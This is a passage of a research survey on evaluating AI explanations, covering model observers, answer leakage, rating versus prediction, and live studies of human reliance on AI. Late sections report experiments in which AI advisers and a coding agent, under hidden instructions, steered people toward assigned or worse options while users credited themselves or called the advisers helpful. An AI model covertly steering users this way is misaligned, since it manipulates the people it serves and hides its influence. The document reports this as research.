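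Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people. They don't treat an observer's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, and they advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between observers.

### A clue that people could use and the model could not

Screening explanations with a model observer is safe only if the model can find whatever useful information the explanations contain. In the 2022 follow-up to the level-design replay, one explanation failed with the model observer but did best with people.

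Khadivpour and colleagues trained one classifier to sort small photographs into ten classes and another to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They then trained observer models to predict whether the classifier had labelled an item correctly, using equal numbers of correctly and wrongly labelled items. One observer received only the item. Others also received a training example, either the one most responsible for the classifier's prediction or the "nearest neighbour", the most similar one from the class the classifier had predicted. For the photographs, another observer received an example chosen with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction depends on each training example.

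| Example shown | Observer, photographs | Observer, reviews | People, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 68.6% | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.2% | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Influence functions | 61.2% | Not tested | 50.2% |
| Most responsible | 64.1% | 74.7% | 62.6% |

Khadivpour and colleagues conclude that the nearest neighbour harmed the observer's performance. The drop was 0.4 percentage points for photographs, or at most 40 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. It was six points for reviews.

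The best result for reviews may be only slightly better than always answering "correct". The review classifier was right 73.3 per cent of the time, so if the test reviews had the same proportion of correct labels, an observer that always gave that answer would have scored 73.3 per cent. That is more than two of the three trained observers scored and only slightly less than the third. The observer that saw the most responsible examples recognised 97.4 per cent of the correct labels, so it probably answered "correct" almost every time. The result for photographs is more convincing, because the published error rates fit a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

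The human study used a different classifier, which sorted larger pictures into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. Each of 300 online workers saw explanations from two methods side by side. They studied five pictures along with the classifier's answers, then had to name the class it had chosen for five more. Besides the three methods in the table, the study included LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which highlight parts of the picture and scored between 54.8 and 56.2 per cent.

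People who saw nearest neighbours scored highest, but they didn't need to understand the classifier to do so. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the nearest neighbour comes from the predicted class, so the participant sees a cat next to a dog and can answer "dog". Always naming the nearest neighbour's class would score 100 per cent, while ignoring the explanations and naming the animal in the picture would score 50 per cent, because the classifier was right on half of the pictures. The study had no group without explanations, so 50 per cent is the most useful benchmark. People who saw nearest neighbours averaged 64.8 per cent, about three tenths of the way from 50 to 100. People who saw examples from influence functions did no better than if they had ignored them.

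The observer could not use this clue because doing so required recognising both the cat and the dog. People do this at a glance, but the observer was a small network with a single convolutional layer, simpler than the classifier it was assessing. Its failure reflected its limited ability to recognise images as much as the quality of the explanation.

The human results also have problems. Each score mixes the effects of two methods, because every participant saw a pair. The reported numbers of participants are also inconsistent. With 300 people spread over the 15 possible pairs, 100 should have seen each method, but the results refer to 75. The votes for the more understandable method add up to 300, one per person, which supports the figure of 100. Whichever figure is right, the only significant differences in this measure of accuracy were that nearest neighbours and most responsible examples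 both beat influence functions.

Khadivpour and colleagues give two different assessments of the observer as a proxy for people. When they present people's results, they write that these "seem to validate" the observer. In their discussion, they write that the human study "complicated this somewhat", because nearest neighbours had hurt the observer but helped people. The second assessment fits the data better. Three methods appear in both experiments, and observers and people agree on only one of the three pairwise comparisons, which is that most responsible examples beat influence functions.

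To reconcile the results, the researchers suggest that nearest neighbours showed people the predicted class without helping them understand the classifier. This is plausible, but they report that the most responsible examples also revealed the class, so the same doubt applies to the method they were promoting.

### Language models as observers

A language model can act as an observer without training on the task because it has already learned what cats and dogs are and can process explanations written for people.

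*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a measure called counterfactual simulatability for language models' explanations of their own answers. It uses the kind of test that Hase and Bansal ran with altered inputs. The observer uses the explanation to infer how the model would answer a new question, or decides that the explanation isn't enough to tell. A good explanation should be general, so that the observer can infer the model's answers to many new questions, and precise, so that those inferences match the model's actual answers.

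The choice of new questions can distort the result. In one example, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so even a sound explanation might not help. The 2023 test also measured only how well observers predicted with an explanation, so it could not show how well they would have done without one.

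Later studies compared observers' predictions with and without explanations. Hong and Roth took yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and changed them in several ways, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". Observers saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, then predicted the model's answer to the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model acting as observer by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. People also predicted better with explanations, in a test based on 50 of the questions. Hong and Roth used the same two-phase design in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) to compare a model's own reasons with descriptions of which parts of the input mattered most.

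The size of the gain therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation. When Hong and Roth added background facts to the questions, the stronger observer was right 62.7 per cent of the time without an explanation, so it had less to gain. The weaker one was right only 40.5 per cent of the time, which is less than guessing would achieve on yes/no questions. Observers could decline to guess, so part of the weaker one's gain may come from answering more often. The kind of changed question that best showed the benefit of explanations also differed between the two observers.

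Mayne and colleagues tried to make gains comparable by dividing each one by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of an observer's error that explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, explanations remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and the gain is one third. The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, most of them real records, such as those of two patients whose details differed in at most two ways. The average accuracy of five observers rose for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. The average normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for predictions about diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

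No explanation could have achieved a normalised gain of 100 per cent, because language models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, an observer that knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8 per cent. The measured gain was 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall from 100 per cent had other causes.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the explanations had to come from the model being explained. They replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The observers did slightly worse with these replacements. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But across the five families, the replacements still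 produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from reading any sensible argument for the answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

All five observers predicted wrongly for 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model. An auditor would want to know whether the same explanations would mislead people, but the experiment included no people.

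### Observers that ignore the explanation

Language models are convenient observers because they know the task, but this knowledge also lets them predict the agent without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, one of which identified people's occupations from short biographies. As in the 2022 picture study, the classifier was right on half of the test items, so an observer that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent.

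Observers scored above 70 per cent on several datasets when given only the class names and a description of the task. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40 per cent of the classifiers' mistakes without having seen any examples of the classifiers' behaviour. Adding examples and explanations changed few of their predictions. One comparison used an explanation that linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth", and another that listed "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Observers averaged 71.2 per cent with each.

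Explanations produced small gains with three of the four language models, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were clearest for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, probably because the observers could not rely on their own answers. Telling the observers explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate.

Poché and colleagues say that their results don't prove that the observers ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that was new. The observers were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations. A small gain from a language-model observer is poor evidence that an explanation would be useless to people, especially when the observer can solve the task alone.

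Several model observers also provide less evidence than the same number of independent people. Three of the language models agreed on about 85 per cent of their predictions. Some of that agreement comes from easy items, but models with similar training may also make the same mistakes. Poché and colleagues recommend reporting each observer's results separately, testing on more of the agent's errors, and choosing tasks that the observer can't solve from general knowledge.

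These weaknesses matter more when researchers train a model to raise the observer's score. *Self-CTRL* proposes rewarding a language model for explanations that let an outside observer predict its behaviour. The model could learn to write whatever raises that particular observer's score. The score would then no longer be an independent test, and researchers would need a different observer, or people, to check the result.

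### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation leaks if it reveals the answer the observer is supposed to predict. The LIME estimate in the first SimEvals test leaked the agent's output, and the nearest neighbours in the picture study leaked the predicted class. If people only need the answer, the system can display it without an explanation. Leakage therefore makes an explanation look more informative about the agent than it is.

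One remedy is to withhold explanations during testing. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", showing it the teacher's explanations during training but not when it had to predict the teacher's answers to new questions. An explanation that only states the answer to one question therefore doesn't help the student with new ones. However, their results with student models differed considerably from their results with people, who worked under different conditions.

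*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also trains one observer with each type of explanation and one without any, and gives every type the same amount of text. But its observers receive explanations for the test questions too, which could leak the answers. It uses the difference in the observers' scores to estimate how useful the explanations are to people, citing a known correlation between the two. The SimEvals results support this for large differences, but the picture study is a counterexample.

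Another remedy, used by Hong and Roth and by Mayne and colleagues, is to ask the observer about a changed input. Their observers saw the model's original answer whether or not they saw the explanation, so an explanation that merely repeated this answer could not produce a gain. Khadivpour and Guzdial's use of the agent's next action served a similar purpose in the level-design replay.

Researchers can also measure leakage and adjust for it. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, first checks whether an observer can predict the agent's output from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. The method then calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and takes the plain average of the two:

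adjusted gain = ½ (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, while the other ten lower it from 50 to 40 per cent. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44 percentage points. The adjusted gain gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (50 − 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points. The leaking cases no longer dominate the result through their number, but they still make it positive. Researchers who want to know what the explanations reveal beyond the answer should look at the non-leaking cases separately.

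Hiding the class names seems simpler and stops the observer from answering from general knowledge, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. An observer choosing between "Class 0" and "Class 1" has to learn this from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested the problem with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a biography labelled "Class 0". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real explanation method they tried. Hiding class names inside the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because words such as "scalpel" would give away the same information. The researchers therefore recommend including an empty explanation of this kind as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it may owe its score to revealing what the labels mean.

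### Predictions and ratings

Language models can also rate explanations. Ratings are easier to collect than predictions because they don't require a question with a right answer. They are also harder to check, because researchers can compare them only with other ratings, whereas a prediction can be compared with what the agent did. People's ratings may not reflect what helps them. In the 2022 picture study, participants preferred Grad-CAM most often, although their accuracy with it was 54.8 per cent, ten points lower than with nearest neighbours.

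In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2026), Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues tested AXIS, a system that explains why a simulated car acted as it did. A language model uses a driving simulator to test what would have happened if, for example, another car had turned or had not been there, then writes an explanation based on the results. In place of human users, a different language model, Claude 3.5, both rated the explanations and predicted the car's goal and next action. It chose each prediction from four options in random order, according to an earlier version of the paper from 2025.

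Without an explanation, the evaluator predicted the goal correctly 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent. The table shows three of the five language models that the researchers used to write explanations with AXIS. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Writer of the explanation | Preference | Perceived correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 73% | 73% |
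| o4-mini | 3.15 | 4.23 | 68% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.37 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% |

The evaluator gave GPT-4.1's explanations the lowest preference ratings of the three but predicted best with them. It rated DeepSeek-R1's much higher, yet predicted slightly worse with them than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations from reasoning models mentioned so many causes that they confused the evaluator. They also found that it gave low preference ratings to explanations without exact times and distances, details that real users might consider unnecessary.

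The differences in prediction are uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 questions per model. GPT-4.1's explanations led to correct predictions of the goal in 59 per cent of cases without AXIS and 73 per cent with it, a difference of about three questions. The comparison of ratings also favours AXIS, because it wrote an explanation after each round of questions to the simulator and the researchers reported the highest-rated one, while the language models without AXIS had only one attempt. The researchers list a comparison with human participants as future work.

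In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge with human ratings. An execution trace is a log of everything an AI agent did during a task, including its searches, calculations and the results it received. Their software turns the trace into a structured report of what the agent still had to establish and what evidence it had at each step. A language model then writes an explanation from this report. They compared this explanation with one that a language model wrote directly from the raw trace, and with one based on a report that a language model had filled in by itself.

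| Source of the explanation | Positive overall rating, people | Positive overall rating, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97% | 91% |
| Report filled in by a language model | 55% | 68% |
| Raw trace | 22% | 83% |

People found most of the explanations from raw traces poor, while the judge approved of most of them and rejected only three of the 18 that people rejected. Vineis and colleagues think the judge may give more weight than people do to fluent writing and apparent completeness, and less to whether the trace supports the explanation's claims. The judge also rated the full method above direct explanation, but by a much smaller margin. On a four-point scale, people rated the full method 0.85 points higher for completeness. In a larger set that only the judge rated, the difference was 0.07 points.

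The judge was better at finding unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the structured report. It rejected 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the trace, but also about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. Vineis and colleagues consider the report a practical substitute for the full trace. However, the full method's explanations were written from that same report, so a judge that uses it as the standard will tend to favour them. People rated 100 per cent of the full method's explanations as faithful, and 87 per cent of those from the language model's own report. The judge rated 97 and 48 per cent as faithful, which widened the full method's lead from 13 points to 49.

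## What live studies find

In the closest live counterpart to Khadivpour and Guzdial's first test, people read an explanation of what an agent just did and then predict what it will do next. Unlike a formula that counts patches, people may skip the explanation, misread it or believe it when they shouldn't.

### Predicting an agent's next move

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations of two simulated rescue workers in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic treats the victims who may be trapped under it. Some agents explore every room first, while others deal with rubble and victims as they find them. A single step into the next room can fit either strategy.

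The method needs only a record of what the agent saw and did. It first trains a decision tree, a branching set of yes/no rules, to imitate the agent. For each action, it gives a language model the rules that lead to that action in the tree, and the language model turns them into a short explanation. If rubble is visible but the rules check only for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the agent is exploring first.

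Twenty-nine university students watched recordings of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- the full method's
- a language model's, based on examples of the agent's states and actions instead of the rules
- a plain template that spelled out the rules
- a human expert's

The main result is an odds ratio of 14.15 in favour of the full method over no explanation. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 14.15 would mean a rise in accuracy from 50 to 93 per cent, or from 20 to 78 per cent, depending on how often students were right without an explanation.

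The paper reports this number inconsistently. The appendix gives 14.15 for the comparison with no explanation, 18.14 for explanations based on states and actions, and 4.01 for the template. The main text gives 4.01 for the comparison with no explanation, which would mean a rise from 50 to 80 per cent. The appendix is probably right, because the 14.15 estimate has the smallest standard error of the three and the students made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind. The improvement is statistically significant whichever number is correct.

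If the appendix is right, explanations based on states and actions were no better than no explanation, so a second look at the recording cannot account for the improvement. The template alone would have multiplied the odds by about 3.5 (14.15 ÷ 4.01), and the language model's rewording would have multiplied them by another four.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their explanations worked as well as the expert's, but the evidence is weak. In 16 pairs of predictions, a student was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10 to 6 split. With so few pairs, only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. When students compared the explanations directly, they clearly preferred the expert's.

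The students' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked the full method's explanations no more than those based on states and actions, even though the latter left them much worse at predicting. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but could have been valid for a different agent. Students also could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

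Many of these explanations name the agent's destination. A student who reads that the engineer is moving south to reach rubble in a particular room only has to continue the route. Such an explanation would be useful to a teammate, but reading it is closer to being told the plan than to understanding the agent.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by explaining the agent's behaviour in one room and testing people on the next. Their agent crosses a room to reach a green square and avoids shapes of a certain colour. Like the driving agent in *D'BEAST*, it estimates the long-run reward of each action, but that single number mixes the attraction of the goal with the danger of the shapes. The researchers therefore trained additional models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward c:

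U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c alone. U_c uses its absolute value to measure how strongly that source affects the agent, whether it attracts or repels. To explain a move, the system compares the agent's route with the one the person expected. It might write that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

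Eighty-one online participants each predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers made sure the first prediction was always wrong by choosing which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered. Participants then saw the right answer and, except in one group, an explanation. The same shape stayed dangerous in the next two rooms.

| Explanation | Both later predictions right | Found it useful | Used its kind of information |
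|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% | 71% |
| Average expected rewards | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% | 28% |
| Heatmap of expected rewards | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% | 21% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | – | – |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. Guessing would get both predictions right 25 per cent of the time, so people learned a good deal just from watching the agent.

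The last column comes from participants' written reasons for their predictions, which a replay could not supply. Most people who saw a heatmap kept predicting from the agent's earlier behaviour, as if they had seen no explanation. One participant wrote, "I tried to read the chart but found it confusing and unclear." The heatmap should have revealed the danger, because expected rewards fall near a dangerous shape, and a trained observer could probably have learned to read it.

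The task was very simple, with two moves and one fact to learn. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also generated explanations for Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which 15 influences affect an agent's search for a diamond. For Crafter, they checked only whether the additional models matched the agent's own estimates, and the two agreed to within about 3 per cent. They report no results from people, so nobody knows whether players could use such complex explanations.

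### Scoring predictions when many moves are possible

Scoring a prediction as right or wrong works when the agent can only go up or down. In Morai Maker, a chunk of a level has 600 positions and 34 possible components, which allows about 20,000 different single additions. A designer who expected a Goomba one tile to the left of where it appeared would be marked wrong, and so would one who expected a pipe at the other end of the chunk.

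*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) had this problem with a much smaller set of moves. In the study, 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. Participants saw zero to three charts of how the agent scored the squares. Each person made four predictions. Ten people got the first right, three got the second right and three got the third right. On the fourth, where the agent had a winning move, about nine in ten were right. When almost everyone is wrong or almost everyone is right, researchers can't tell whether an explanation helped.

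Their solution is to give partial credit based on the agent's own scores:

loss in value = agent's score for its move − agent's score for the predicted move

loss in rank = number of places the predicted move is below the agent's move in its ranking

On the first prediction, the agent scored its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009. On the second prediction, the scores were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A person who picked the second-best square would have a loss in rank of 1 both times, but a loss in value of 0.0109 the first time and 0.0427 the second. Loss in value therefore reflects how close the agent's decision was. Loss in rank is more useful when the scores have no clear meaning.

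On the second prediction, only three people named the right square, but 62 per cent chose another of the agent's top four. Most participants had a fair idea of which squares the agent ranked highly, but this shows only when near misses earn partial credit.

Koujalgi and colleagues also compared the agent's ranking of squares with a ranking based on each group's votes. They first used a standard measure of overlap, but it failed on an obvious case. A group in which everyone had predicted correctly scored only 0.57, because its list had just one entry, while a group with some votes for the third-best square scored 0.65. They changed the formula so that the perfect group scored 1 and the other 0.955.

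Partial-credit scoring added little evidence about the explanations. It found one significant difference between groups, where right-or-wrong scoring had found none. On the first prediction, people who saw a particular pair of charts chose squares that the agent ranked an average of 15.4 places below its own move, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no charts. The p-value was 0.042, but the researchers tested four predictions on several measures, so this one result may well be due to chance. They also rescored an earlier experiment in which 124 people chose among four moves, and found no significant differences.

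Khadivpour and Guzdial's local overlap ratio also gives partial credit, but for predicted additions that look like the agent's. Loss in value gives credit for predictions that the agent rates about as highly as its own move, even if they look nothing like it. The level-design network estimates the value of every possible addition, so researchers could use both measures in a live study of Morai Maker.

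### From predicting the agent to deciding with it

In their 2020 food experiments, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that results from a prediction task did not carry over to real decisions. To decide well, people have to recognise when the agent is wrong, and a designer who can predict its every move may still not know which ones to delete.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out which panel was missing from a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time.

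Seeing the AI's explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If that was roughly true of these puzzles, people would have done much better by always copying its answer. Their main mistake was following the AI too little, which is easy to overlook because most of the literature is about people following it too much.

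The next two experiments compared different kinds of help, with 20 people in each group. One used visual puzzles and the other used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person answered ten questions, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on six. Accuracy therefore depends on two separate abilities:

accuracy = 0.6 × share of right AI answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong AI answers corrected

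| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
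| | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected fewer than half as many errors as people who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper emphasized results like this. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), that version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence in AI and reliance on it. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues published a revision with a new title and a more cautious conclusion. The differences in error correction (p = 0.055) and accuracy among the four kinds of AI help were not statistically significant.

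A person who rejected the AI's wrong answer but then chose another wrong one counted as a failure, and people working without AI solved only 24.6 per cent of these puzzles, so the 16.2 per cent understates how often people noticed a mistake. The groups also used different AI systems. The group that read explanations got its answers from a language model, while the group that saw probabilities got them from a specialised puzzle-solver. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the kind of mistakes each system made.

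On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with showing only the answer. Of these, 16 came from people following right answers more often and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Only the group that read explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. The results may differ from those for visual patterns because readers can more easily check a verbal argument against the question. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be a copying error, but follow-up comparisons support the accuracy result.

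Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. The LSAT experiment is a small counterexample, but people in it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues also replayed the recorded puzzle answers under a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's. The rule scored 69.5 per cent, nine points more than the best live group, without using any explanations. But nobody has worked under it, and people who knew that the system would often overrule them might try less hard.

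Average accuracy can hide large changes in reliance, so a log that records only overall accuracy can miss them. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some of them with an AI assistant. Their accuracy was 62.5 per cent without an assistant, 61.7 per cent with one assistant and 64.5 per cent with another. But assistance cut the share of errors they caught where the AI was wrong from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, while improving their judgement where it was right.

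### Accepted suggestions and independent judgement

The puzzles and the LSAT questions have right answers, but designing a level, like much professional work, mostly involves choosing between reasonable options. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that measured how far an agent's preference determines such choices.

They gave 50 specialists in causal inference data from a fictional farming cooperative. With the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the analysts had to estimate the benefit of an advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices they had to make first:

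- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms
- whether to assess all the members' farms or only those in the programme
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

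The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin toss must have determined at least 72 per cent of these choices.

The random assignment revealed the agent's influence. An ordinary agent might instead have favoured the same measure for everyone, such as yield per hectare. If the average result holds for that measure, about 86 per cent of the analysts would have used it, and the log would show strong agreement among professionals. The log would show equally strong agreement on yield per unit of cost if the agent had favoured that. An accepted suggestion in a log is therefore not evidence that the user judged it independently.

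Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent's influence on that recommendation is less certain. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

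The trial does not show that the analysts made bad decisions, because both options were defensible every time. Some may have found the agent's arguments convincing, and others may have gone along with them to save effort. The trial also does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the agent never made a suggestion without arguing for it. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

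Even so, the result matters for the Morai Maker logs. Guzdial and colleagues rewarded their agent for every addition a designer kept, treating this as approval. Khadivpour and Guzdial treated a change of mind as evidence that the designer's first decision was a mistake. In the Anthropic trial, the agent's preference also had a 53-point effect on whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken, so a recorded change of mind may reflect the agent's persuasion as much as the user's better judgement.

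### Attention and effort in longer tasks

People's attention to an agent can change during a session. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent of the physicians volunteered that the AI had become worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which researchers often recommend as a safeguard. In the last block, that group was right 52 per cent of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65 per cent of the time.

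A replay would treat each of those heart sounds as a separate case, so it could not show whether an explanation would have helped the physicians notice the AI's decline. A behaviour model could show this only if its training data included people who had worked with a deteriorating AI.

Live studies can also record how people divide the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. Comparing participants using only a log of completed tasks would therefore favour those who checked less.

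In a team, the person who notices a problem may not be the one who fixes it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) follows a person and several AI agents through three experiments at an X-ray facility. The person caught another team member's error in 18, 8 and 18 per cent of all corrections, but made only one fix, so a log of edits would miss nearly all of these catches. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The experiments did not compare explanations, so they cannot show whether better ones would have helped the person catch more errors.

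### Weaknesses of live studies

Most of these studies were small. If about 70 per cent of people succeed at a task, two groups of 20 would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The 31-point advantage of the sentences about influences was just above that threshold. Researchers would need about 330 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The two live tests of policies learned from logs, with 316 and 964 participants, were large for this field.

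Participants may also have little reason to care. Alabdulkarim and colleagues paid online workers $3.75 for about ten minutes. Koujalgi and colleagues paid $20 for a two-hour session regardless of performance, and they acknowledge that a professional analyst would have more reason to assess an agent carefully. They also could not tell whether participants had looked at the charts. Random assignment controls what appears on the screen but doesn't ensure that participants read it.

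Researchers usually set the AI's error rate too. In Cohen and colleagues' second and third experiments, the AI was wrong on four questions out of ten, and in the 2022 crowd study of training examples, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures. Frequent errors give researchers more data on how people respond to mistakes. But someone who works every day with an agent that is wrong one time in a hundred may stop checking it, and a short session with a poor agent is weak evidence of how that person behaves.

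Questionnaires don't make up for these limits. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with AI advisers. Two of the three advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87 and 79 per cent of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one.

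Live studies and logs can both miss people who give up. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations and finds that users restarted after a problem in only 0.8 per cent of them. That figure leaves out anyone who simply closed the chat. Paid participants have a reason to stay until the end, so a live study may also not show that an explanation is tiresome enough to drive ordinary users away.

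## When a live user study is needed

Live studies are expensive and have weaknesses of their own, so they make sense only when cheaper evidence can't support the claim. The table lists five claims about an explanation, from easiest to hardest to support, with the weakest evidence that would be enough for each.

| Claim | Weakest sufficient evidence | New participants? |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the agent's actions | A replay or stand-in observer predicts better with it than with no explanation or a random one | No |
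| It beats a simple baseline | It also beats a cheap rival, such as the most similar training level, and loses its advantage when researchers shuffle the explanations among the cases | No |
| People can use it | People predict the agent better with it than without it, on questions whose answers it doesn't give away | Yes |
| It improves joint results | Results on the real task improve when chance decides who sees it | Yes, unless a randomised log already contains it |
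| It stays useful over time | The improvement persists after weeks of use, counting people who gave up | Yes, unless such a log covers the whole period |

Real users become necessary for testing the third claim, because simulated users cannot replace them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Khadivpour and Guzdial's next-action test gives some support to the first claim but does not support the second, because they compared their levels only with random ones.

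An explanation that fails either of the first two tests usually isn't worth a live study, unless the failure comes from the observer. In the 2022 picture study, for example, the small network could not use a clue that people could.

### What makes a proxy valid

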